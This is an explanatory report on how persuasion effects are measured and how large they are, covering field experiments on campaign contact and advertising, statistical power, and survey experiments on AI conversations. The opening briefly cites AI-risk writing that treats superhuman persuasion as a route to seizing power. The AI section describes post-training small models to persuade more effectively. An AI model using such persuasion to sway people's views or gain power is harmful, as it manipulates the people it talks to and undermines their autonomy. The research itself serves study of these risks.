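# The Predictability and Durability of Mass Persuasion Effects

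## What a persuasion effect is and how it is measured

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people think or do. Its channels include advertising, news, propaganda, campaign contact (letters, phone calls and home visits) and, more recently, conversations with AI systems. Researchers disagree sharply about how effective it can be.

Some writers on the risks of AI treat persuasion as a route to power. Clark (2026) wrote in the AI newsletter *Import AI 462* that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control it "can change society". Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group might seize power, lists persuasion among the superhuman capabilities that could help, along with weapons development and cyber offence. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a persuader only a little better than humans would be enough.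 Such fears are common enough that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took them as the starting point for experiments with 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, drew on 49 field experiments and found that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' votes in general elections is zero. The canvassing organisation that worked with them could find persuadable voters in some states, but only by running large experiments first. *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow's (2009) survey of the evidence from economics, marketing and politics, describes tests that the brewer Anheuser-Busch ran between 1962 and 1964, in which different markets got different amounts of television advertising. Sales rose both where the firm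 spent more and where it spent less, and the firm cut its advertising in most markets.

Some of this disagreement is about the facts, but some of it arises because people quote numbers that measure different things. Readers need to know what each number measures before they can use it.

### An old argument

Worry about mass persuasion is at least a century old. Mass advertising spread in the late nineteenth century, and governments ran large propaganda campaigns in the early twentieth. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann described citizens as largely at the mercy of persuaders, because democracy asks for their opinions on matters they cannot experience directly. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, replied in 1928 that even distorted messages often inform. Neither man could point to much measurement of persuasion. That began to change in the late 1930s, when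 Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian émigré psychologist, ran an Office of Radio Research with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. To test how well radio propaganda worked, the office developed a method of interviewing the same people repeatedly, which *Radio Research 1942-1943*, one of its own volumes, calls the panel method.

Lazarsfeld used a panel to study voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. Local interviewers questioned the same voters several times between May and October, as Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)* recounts, and Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published the results as *The People's Choice*. After months of campaigning, most respondents were surer of the views they had started with. Very few changed party, and those who did had, if anything, seen less of the campaign than the rest. A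 second panel study, published in 1954, had similar results, and in 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper concluded from the research that mass communication reinforces existing opinions more often than it changes them. This view, known as "minimal effects", dominated the field for decades. Lowery and De Fleur caution in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, a history of such studies, that one Ohio county in 1940 is a narrow base for a universal law.

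### Assigned, reached and persuaded

The Erie County panel also had a weakness that studying more counties would not have fixed. Repeated interviews can identify who changed, but not what would have happened to the same people without the campaign. Voters who follow politics closely may see the most advertising and also be the hardest to move, so the switchers' light exposure is poor evidence of how heavier exposure would have affected them. Critics also objected, as Kalla and Broockman report, that if each party immediately answers the other's advertising, two strong effects may cancel out and look like none.

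Experiments deal with both problems by creating the missing comparison. In this report, a persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people randomly assigned to receive a message and people assigned not to receive it. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book draft on how people respond to political arguments, illustrates the idea with two versions of a Thanksgiving dinner. In one, an uncle harangues a progressive relative about immigration and the need for a border wall. In the other, he stays at home. Over dessert, the relative answers three questions on a scale from 1 to 100. Without the uncle, the answers are 2 for the wall, 20 for spending on other border security and 90 for how much the relative likes him. With him, they are 1, 25 and 8. The conversation therefore had an effect of minus 1 on support for the wall, plus 5 on support for border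 spending and minus 82 on affection. It made the relative furious, but also moved the relative slightly towards the uncle's position on border spending. Coppock warns that observers often mistake such anger for a failure to persuade.

A researcher cannot observe the same person both with and without a message, so they randomly assign many people either to get the message (the treatment group) or not (the control group), and compare the groups' averages afterwards. With enough people, the two groups are similar in everything that might matter, including things nobody thought to record. In a survey experiment, the researcher recruits participants, shows some of them the message and questions everyone, usually right away. A field experiment tests people in their ordinary lives, for example by comparing voters who do and do not get a canvasser's visit. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The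 Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, estimate that detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation costs under $500 with a survey experiment on an online labour market and easily over $1,000,000 with a field experiment of the usual design.

Much of that gap comes from people who never get the message. Suppose a campaign assigns half the voters on a list to a doorstep visit, and canvassers talk to one in five of them. If the conversation moves those voters by 5 points, the assigned half moves by an average of 5 × 0.20 = 1 point, because four-fifths of it heard nothing. Researchers call the 1 point the intent-to-treat effect, the effect on everyone assigned to contact. The 5 points are the complier average causal effect, the effect on those whom the canvassers reached. Researchers can measure the 1 point directly and divide it by the contact rate to recover the 5, provided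 that canvassers visit nobody in the control group and that assignment changes opinions only through the visit.

Canvassing firms have an incentive to quote the 5, the effect on people reached, but a reader who wants to know whether the programme will shift a town needs the 1, the effect on everyone the campaign tried to contact. The larger figure also describes only the kind of person who opens the door, and people who don't might have responded differently. Kalla and Broockman use the effect on people reached wherever a study allows it. This makes their near-zero average more telling, because the effect on everyone a campaign tried to contact would be smaller still.

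A placebo group lets researchers estimate the effect on the people reached with fewer surveys. Canvassers also visit the control group but talk about something unrelated, such as recycling, which Broockman and colleagues used as the placebo in a study of abortion attitudes. The researchers then survey and compare only the people who answered the door in each group, since the rest would add noise and survey costs. David Nickerson made the statistical case for this design in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* in 2005. Without a placebo, the number of people the experiment must include is proportional to one over the square of the contact rate; with a placebo, it is proportional to one over the contact rate. When canvassers reach a quarter of their list, the placebo cuts the number of surveys sixteenfold. The design works only if the same sort of people open the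 door to both kinds of visitor, the placebo conversation doesn't change the opinion being studied, and the same sort of people drop out of both groups.

People dropping out of an experiment can bias its results without anyone noticing. Broockman and colleagues give the example of telephone calls for Hillary Clinton that put Donald Trump's supporters off answering a later survey. The remaining treatment group then looks more favourable to Clinton, even though nobody has changed their mind. Interviewing everyone before the campaign starts makes this bias much easier to detect.

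The meaning of a "point" also varies. On an agreement scale from 0 to 100, a one-point effect is a shift in the average, so everybody may have moved by one point, or one person in fifty may have moved by fifty. A point of vote share means that one voter in a hundred now chooses differently. No fixed rate converts one into the other. Coppock's diner, for example, went from 20 to 25 on border spending and would still vote against it. Agreement scales also differ in length. When Coppock and two collaborators gave people an opinion article by Senator Rand Paul supporting a flat tax, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards it by between half a point and one point on a scale from 1 to 7. A full point on that scale is a sixth of the range, or nearly 17 points out of 100. Researchers also code votes differently. Some code a vote for the opponent as −1 and a vote for their own side as +1, so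 when one voter in a hundred switches sides, the recorded effect is 0.02. Kalla and Broockman recode such results to 0 and 1, so the same switch counts as one point of vote share.

Economists often report another quantity, the persuasion rate: of the people who received a message and were not already doing what it urged, the percentage who changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

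where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act as the persuader wishes, eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would act with no message at all. Their own example is a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout in the treatment group comes out 1 point higher than in the control group, which sounds feeble. But only 10 per cent of the treatment group got the letter, so the effect on recipients was 10 points. And 80 per cent would have voted anyway, which leaves only 20 per cent to win over. Ten out of twenty is a persuasion rate of 50 per cent.

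The persuasion rate allows comparison between very different cases. In American towns whose cable systems carried Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 was about 0.4 points higher. Access to NTV, Russia's one independent television network, raised the opposition's vote share by 2.2 points in 1999. In an experiment in Virginia, sending randomly chosen households the *Washington Post* for about a month raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points. The persuasion rates are much closer together, at 11.6, 10.2 and 20 per cent, because they account for how many people the message reached, which differed greatly among the three cases. The rate is a poor guide for forecasting an election, though, since a high rate can accompany a tiny change in the result. It also depends on assumptions, including that exposure is random and that the rate is the same for everybody. *Identifying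 the Effect of Persuasion* proves that the commonly used measure generally misses the true causal rate and often overstates it.

### Why small effects are hard to see

A one-point shift can decide a close election, and it is very difficult to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered statisticians a rule worth memorising for an experiment with two equal groups:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

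In the formula n = 16σ²/δ², n is the number of people in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome (how much people differ), and δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions of allowing a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists and requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference, which is √(2σ²/n). Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

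For a choice between two candidates, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is one candidate's share. It peaks at 0.25 when the vote is evenly split. Detecting a one-point change then takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 people in each group, while a five-point change takes 1,600. Halving the change quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a half-point change takes 160,000 in each group.

Field experiments are expensive because of these numbers. In the canvassing example, where a 5-point effect on one voter in five shrinks to 1 point overall, Broockman and colleagues calculate that the experiment needs 80,000 completed surveys, at a cost of $520,000. If the canvassers had reached everybody, it would have needed 3,200 surveys, at a cost of $20,800. Both figures assume that everyone answers the survey. At a response rate of 10 per cent, the campaign would have to try 400,000 doors to get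 40,000 responses from the treatment group. Broockman and colleagues propose combining a placebo with an online survey before treatment and several questions on the same subject. In their own study, answers to a set of questions before the campaign predicted 81 per cent of the variation afterwards, leaving 19 per cent as noise. For one typical canvassing design, they estimate that using all these methods together cuts the cost from over $1,000,000 to about $20,000.

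Lehr's rule can be rearranged as δ = 4σ/√n, which gives a quick check on any published claim. With 1,000 people in each group and an evenly split outcome, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If it finds no significant effect, there may well still be a real gain of 3 points. Significant results from small studies also deserve suspicion, because only a large estimate can pass the test in a small sample, whether luck or persuasion made it large. In 1956 the political scientist Samuel Eldersveld reported very large effects of personal contact on turnout from a sample of 391 voters. Even split into just two groups, a sample of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more.

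### From one effect to a lasting change

An effect on the people reached, measured at once, is still a long way from a change in the public. The estimate that connects them has a simple form:

lasting net change = (share reached × immediate effect × share retained) − (the same product for opponents)

The share retained is the part of the immediate effect that remains on the day that matters. Coppock estimates that typical effects after ten days are a third to a half of their original size. The same calculation for the opponents needs separate evidence. A rival campaign cannot aim its reply at a treatment group it doesn't know about, so an experiment measures what one side's message adds while everything else, including the other side's efforts, continues as before. The multiplication also assumes that the people a campaign reaches respond like the people in the experiment. This assumption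 is least safe when the experiment was a survey and the campaign is an advertisement that viewers can ignore.

Suppose a message raises a candidate's vote share by 5 points among those who see it, a generous figure for a general election. If it reaches 30 per cent of voters and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day, it adds 0.30 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.6 points. If the other side has an equally effective message that reaches 20 per cent of voters, that side gains 0.4 points, and the net change is 0.2 points. By Lehr's rule, an experiment to confirm that change would need a million people in each group, so in practice an analyst has to measure reach, initial effect and persistence separately and multiply them.

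Errors in the three factors also multiply. If each factor could be half or twice the analyst's best guess, the product could be anywhere from an eighth of the central figure to eight times it. The opponents' product is just as uncertain, so with 0.6 on one side and 0.4 on the other, the net change could go in either direction.

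## Estimating the immediate effect of campaign contact and advertising

Any estimate of lasting change starts with the size of the immediate effect, which limited reach and fading over time can only reduce. For American election campaigns, the fullest evidence comes from the 49 field experiments that Kalla and Broockman assembled. In each experiment, a real campaign chose the voters and the message, so the results reflect the effects of what campaigns do in practice.

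### Letters, calls and home visits

Forty of the experiments already existed. Kalla and Broockman found them by starting with an earlier list, circulating it to other researchers and asking those who had run most of the studies what was missing. They included only studies whose designs could credibly separate a campaign's effect from its audience's prior leanings. Most were randomised trials. They also excluded effects on subgroups that researchers had chosen only after seeing the data. The campaigns used post, telephone calls, home visits, leaflets, television and online advertising.

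When contact came within two months of a general election, its average effect on the vote was zero. The best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800 (0.1 points of vote share), and the most optimistic reading of the literature gives one in 175 (0.6 points). Misreporting to interviewers doesn't explain the result, because the average effect was −0.02 points in experiments that randomised whole precincts, the small areas in which Americans vote, and used official returns. Selective publication doesn't explain it either, because it tends to inflate averages, and enquiries turned up at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

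The evidence was weakest for personal contact. Eight earlier studies of calls and visits near an election found an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1. Yet research on turnout suggested that talking to people face to face should work best. So in 2015 and 2016 Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation.

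In the experiments, Working America invited voters by post to an online survey with dozens of questions, many unrelated to politics, so that respondents would not connect it with the canvassers who came later. It then randomly assigned those who answered to a political visit or a placebo visit. The two scripts were the same until the canvasser had established who was at the door. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family and how the voter would choose that day, presented Working America as independent of any party, and went through the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named. The organisation then offered gift cards for follow-up surveys to everyone in both groups whom the canvassers had spoken to.

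Because ballots are secret, the studies measured outcomes with surveys that asked voters which candidate they preferred, how they rated each candidate and sometimes who was better qualified. Kalla and Broockman combined these answers into one score and expressed effects in standard deviations of that score. Vote choice has a standard deviation of 0.5 in an evenly split race, so they multiplied each effect by 0.5 to approximate the change in vote share. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations becomes about 5 percentage points.

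For the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction from the one intended, with a standard error of one point. Adding the older studies of personal contact changes the average to 0.58 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The best guess is therefore about zero, though the results are also consistent with a gain of a point and a half among the people reached, but not with a gain of five points.

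### Where campaigns did persuade

Working America's canvassing was unusually effective. Its visits in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43 per cent more than such visits usually do. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. That is nearly three times the average effect in other primaries. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects both in primaries and in ballot measures, the policy questions that voters decide directly.

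Primaries and ballot measures have no party label to guide the voter. A small test in the North Carolina study also suggests that campaign contact has larger effects when that label is missing. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about two other contests. The leaflet for a nonpartisan seat on the state Supreme Court moved support by about 9 points. The leaflet for the governor's race, in which party labels did appear, had a smaller effect that was not distinguishable from zero. Some voters may have had the leaflet beside them while they answered the survey, so the 9-point estimate could be too high.

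In general elections, effects appeared in only two circumstances, one of which was early contact measured immediately. In late summer 2016, home visits raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. The gain had faded by election day, and when canvassers repeated the programme that autumn, it had no effect even at first. Mailings in state legislative races and television advertising for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, followed the same pattern. A well-designed experiment run in spring can therefore mislead a campaign about the message's effect in October.

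The other circumstance was a campaign that spent heavily to find voters who would care about an opponent's unusually unpopular position. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters about the issue before the Senate election. Many supporters of abortion rights did not realise that the Republican senator only partly shared their view. The group wrote only to those supporters, and their vote moved by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, a leaflet attacked the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters responded well to it and white voters badly. Working America had not predicted this and learned it only from its own experiment, after which it dropped many white voters from its lists.

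The last such case was the presidential race in Ohio, where visits to voters whom an earlier experiment had identified as persuadable raised Hillary Clinton's support by about 3 points. That estimate comes from comparing changes over time among voters with and without a visit, which is weaker evidence than random assignment provides. Kalla and Broockman warn that all of these exceptions could be flukes. The Oregon method is also limited in reach, because most voters don't answer surveys and a campaign can't sort people whose views it doesn't know.

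### Advertisements in front of a survey panel

Few of the 49 experiments tested television or online advertising, where campaigns spend much of their money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested advertisements in surveys during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the polling company YouGov supplied a new national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of two campaign advertisements, both of them (in most weeks), or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo. Everyone then answered a short questionnaire. In total, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

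On average, an advertisement moved the target candidate's rating by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over one point out of 100. It moved intended votes by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the effect on votes could be zero.

Coppock and colleagues found almost no evidence that small average effects conceal large effects on the right people at the right moment, as many researchers had supposed. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and ads from outside groups did no better than those from the candidates' own campaigns. Independents were no easier to move than partisans, and people in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded much like everyone else. Democrats responded more to ads for their own side, but Republicans did not.

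The evidence for a small average effect is stronger than the evidence that advertisements barely differ. The 1,000 participants were split among four conditions, so about 250 people saw each advertisement. By Lehr's rule, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only vote differences of about 13 points, before any adjustment for party and background. The estimated spread of true effects on the vote was 2 points, nearly three times the average effect. If true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about one advertisement in six gains 2.7 points or more, and over a third lose votes. But the spread is uncertain, since a test could not rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) obtained a larger archive of 617 campaign advertisements from the testing company Swayable, which allows a better estimate of the spread.

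The same data show how a literature can overstate persuasion. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen four effects from 59 experiments, three of them in October, and researchers might have developed a theory to explain the timing. The largest positive effect was 0.43 points on the five-point scale. The original article put it above 0.5. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this error and seven others, none of which changes a conclusion.

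### Testing a whole campaign

Nearly all of this evidence measures the effect of adding one message to everything else a voter hears. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, quote a pollster who compared such tests to checking somebody's health after a single potato chip. The complaint is reasonable because small effects might add up, but they can't add up linearly. The average Facebook user saw 132 political advertisements in the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, which at 0.7 points each would have added 92 points. Returns must diminish at some point, and only a test of a full campaign can show where.

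Aggarwal and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with Acronym, a left-leaning organisation that spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. Acronym targeted voters in five battleground states who had middling scores for both Trump support and likelihood of voting, and who paid little attention to politics or were unlikely to have a degree. Before the campaign began, it randomly selected a control group that would see none of its advertisements. The comparison covers almost 2 million people, including about 288,000 controls. People in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements.

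Average turnout did not change. The estimate was −0.06 percentage points with a standard error of 0.12, which is precise enough to exclude an overall effect of even half a point. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). Acronym spent $4.46 per person, as *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* confirms, so each additional voter among the Biden leaners cost over $1,100, and some of those voters may have chosen Trump.

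The researchers used public records of who voted, which don't show how anyone voted, so the experiment didn't measure persuasion directly. The campaign may have changed votes among people who would have gone to the polls anyway. The drop in turnout among Trump leaners may also have been a kind of persuasion, if some of them thought worse of Trump and stayed at home.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, examined voting. With the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms, they replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other advertisements for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Participants knew that researchers might alter their feeds, but not that the study was about advertising. The researchers found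 no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, belief in the election's legitimacy, turnout or opinion of Trump. They could exclude an effect on turnout larger than about 0.7 points.

Among presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46 per cent asked for donations and only 26 per cent aimed to persuade. Democrats saw mostly Democratic advertisements and Republicans mostly Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer advertisements than those who had already chosen a candidate. The experiment's results therefore apply to a medium that campaigns used mainly to raise money from supporters.

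Removing both sides' advertisements at once could also let opposite effects cancel in the overall result. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each party's advertisements on its own supporters. The estimate was 2 net votes per 100 Facebook users, counting a voter who switches sides as two, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 4.2. This is not statistically significant by the usual convention, but an effect at the upper end would matter a great deal in a close state. The interval excludes effects above 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending, while an earlier estimate for television is about 6 votes per $1,000. The data are thus compatible with online advertising having no effect or being much more cost-effective than television.

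Most other online field tests also find small or null effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised Facebook and Instagram advertisements across precincts in a 2018 Florida election for the US House of Representatives and compared official results. The estimated effect on vote share was close to zero and fairly precise. But the campaign was small, and when Allcott and colleagues convert the result to votes per 1,000 views, the standard error is about 8 votes, so the result is weak evidence about what a heavier campaign could do. Their comparison also includes a Mexican municipal election in which advertisements about the incumbents' record yielded 23 votes per 1,000 views, far above any American estimate, though with a standard error of 14.

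*Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan and colleagues, 2024) reports three British experiments in which advertisements reached many people and drew relatively high engagement, yet did not raise registrations among the low-registration groups they targeted. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that even taking people off the platforms in the last weeks before the 2020 American election had little or no effect on their political views.

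### Television and the less visible races

Researchers cannot randomly withhold a presidential candidate's television advertising on a national scale, so they use the borders between television markets. Neighbouring counties in the same state can be in different markets and therefore receive different amounts of campaign advertising. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared such counties and also tracked how a county's vote changed as the balance of advertising shifted, for elections from 2000 to 2018. They found that television advertising affected votes, slightly in presidential races and much more in contests lower on the ballot, such as those for state attorney general or treasurer. The effect came mostly from persuasion and much less from getting a party's own supporters to vote.

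This effect is larger than the near-zero average from the field experiments, but the two findings are compatible. Most of those experiments measured one extra contact, while these estimates measure a large difference in advertising over a season. The estimates also rest on the assumption, which experiments don't need, that nothing else affecting the vote changes at the border along with the advertising. According to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, the three political scientists concede "significant limitations to what we know" about the effects of televised campaigns.

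### Party loyalty or old news

Campaign contact and advertising may have small effects because voters are so attached to their party that no argument against it persuades them. Alternatively, voters may be willing to respond to an argument they had not heard, but have already heard the campaign's arguments by the time it reaches them. The difference matters to persuaders because only in the second case could a new argument change voters' minds.

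The field experiments fit both accounts. Party labels don't distinguish the candidates in a primary, which fits the first account, and the candidates are often obscure, which fits the second. Kalla and Broockman combine the two, arguing that the party label settles most choices and that news coverage has already given voters whatever information they care to retain. Some details favour the second account. The Ohio voters who moved towards the Democratic candidate in August belonged to the same parties in October. Independents, who have the least party loyalty to overcome, were no easier to persuade in either the canvassing studies or the advertising surveys.

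In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2022), the same two researchers later tested whether these effects are small because voters are loyal to their party or because they already know the candidates. They ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people around the 2020 presidential election. If party loyalty were the only reason, information about either candidate should have had no effect. If familiarity mattered, information about Biden should have had more effect than information about Trump, whom voters had watched as president for nearly four years. Information about Biden had more effect, and people were willing to change their vote even in a highly partisan contest. Party loyalty surely limits persuasion, but lack of novelty explains a good part of why campaigns persuade so little.

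This account also explains why television advertising helps candidates for state treasurer more than candidates for president. Its weakness is that people in a survey read what the researchers give them. The experiments therefore show the effect of new information on people who take it in, but not whether a campaign in the last weeks of an election could find such information and get people to pay attention to it.

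### Why advertisers often cannot tell

Companies can struggle to measure the returns to advertising, even though they spend far more on it than political campaigns do and many can observe every sale. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large online field experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. For the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on the money spent was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company could run an experiment of that size and still not know whether it had lost half its money or made a large profit.

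The trouble is that individual purchases vary enormously. Most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a great deal, and Lewis and Rao found that a standard deviation ten times the average is common. Suppose customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and a campaign costs 20 cents per person. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the campaign must raise sales by 40 cents per person to break even. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 40-cent increase takes

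16 × 100² / 0.40² = 1,000,000 people in each group.

That is only enough to distinguish a campaign that breaks even from one that has no effect. A 25 per cent return requires 50 cents, 10 cents more than breaking even, and detecting that difference takes 16 million people in each group. Few companies have enough customers to run such an experiment.

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not cannot replace a randomized experiment, because advertisers target likely buyers and even a small difference between the two groups can obscure an effect of a few cents.

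Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, used data on 288 consumer brands to estimate that doubling television advertising would raise the typical brand's sales by about 1 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands were losing money on advertising at the margin, so cutting some of it would have raised their profits. Only about a third earned a positive return on their television advertising as a whole. These are observational estimates, and a brand may have reasons to advertise that don't appear in sales. Even so, they weaken the argument that advertising must persuade because companies keep paying for it, since a company can overspend for years without finding out when feedback is this poor.

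### Small effects and close elections

A tiny effect can still decide an election, as Coppock and colleagues note about their own results. They conclude that campaigns may be right to buy television time. The arithmetic supports them in some elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. To reverse that, Al Gore's campaign needed 269 Bush voters to switch. If it persuaded one in every 800 people it reached, it would have had to reach about 215,000, which is well within a presidential campaign's means.

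Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes, a margin most people would also call close. Clinton needed 5,353 of his voters to switch to her. If one in 800 people switched after being contacted, her campaign would have had to reach almost 4.3 million people in a state where about 4.8 million voted. At the optimistic rate of one in 175, it would have had to reach fewer than a million. Whether the campaign could have changed the result therefore depends on whether the effect is closer to 0.1 or 0.6 points, which the field experiments cannot settle, and on the margin, which nobody knows until the votes are counted.

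Kalla and Broockman found that home visits raised turnout in the 2016 presidential election by nearly 2.5 points, and they estimate that canvassers would have gained more net votes by turning out existing supporters than by trying to persuade voters. They also acknowledge that many effects too small for any experiment to detect could add up across a campaign, and suggest that a party test this by randomly assigning whole strategies to legislative districts.

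Small effects cannot make a trivial effort decisive. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that $150,000 of Russian spending on Facebook advertisements could have tipped the 2016 election by changing who turned out, as many commentators suggested afterward. At Acronym's rate of $4.46 a person, the Russian money would have covered about 34,000 people. A turnout effect of 0.4 points among them comes to roughly 135 voters, spread over the states the advertisements reached.

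## Estimating the immediate effect of a conversation with AI

In survey experiments, a conversation with an AI system typically moves people's stated opinion of a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The systems are large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can discuss almost any subject in writing.

In most of the experiments, paid participants rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, a model argues for that position over several exchanges, and the participants rate their agreement again. The researchers then compare these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

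### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who published it in *Science* in 2025. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments covered 707 political positions and 19 models, from some small enough to run on a laptop to the largest then available. Participants had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

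The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by a model moved readers by 6.1 points in one experiment and 6.9 in another, so much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Talking to the same model added about 3 points in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Among commercial models, however, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. Outside observers believe that two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released seven months apart, are the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in training computation. The likely cause is post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after the main training on text. Developers don't publish the details, so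 nobody outside OpenAI can say which adjustment mattered.

The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. One method added 2.3 points to openly available models that had started at 7.3, but only 0.6 points to commercial models that had started at 9.8. Another method had no detectable effect. The first method made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, so a persuader would not need a leading AI company's resources to reach that level.

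Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. After the 2016 American election, many people feared that campaigns could sway voters by tailoring messages to individual profiles. That can work only if different people respond to different arguments, and Coppock and colleagues had already found that very different kinds of voters respond similarly to campaign advertisements.

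The choice of argument mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction, as was imitating deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing. These approaches may work better for human persuaders, because a listener may not believe that a machine sympathises.

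To estimate what a determined persuader might achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations that should have been the most effective, given their AI model, training and instructions. The statistical model predicted each conversation's effect without using its result, which guards against selecting lucky outcomes. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

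### Preferences between candidates

Voters may hold firmer views about politicians than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the candidates in conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants' preferences shifted by 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale in the American presidential race and by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

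The American figure is larger than the one-point change in a candidate's rating that Coppock and colleagues found for a single advertisement, though a conversation takes much longer. The comparison is also indirect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from earlier experiments, which had different participants and settings.

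Familiarity with the candidates may limit persuasion, which would explain the gap between the countries, since few politicians have ever had as much coverage as the American candidates of 2024. Stronger party loyalty in the United States could also explain the gap, and the three elections differed in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right. In either case, a conversation's effect on policy opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on a presidential vote.

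### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found the two about equally persuasive on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between comparisons by much more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested single messages, which give AI less of an advantage than conversations do. The search for studies ended in May 2025 and some of the models dated back to GPT-3, so the average describes weaker systems than the latest ones.

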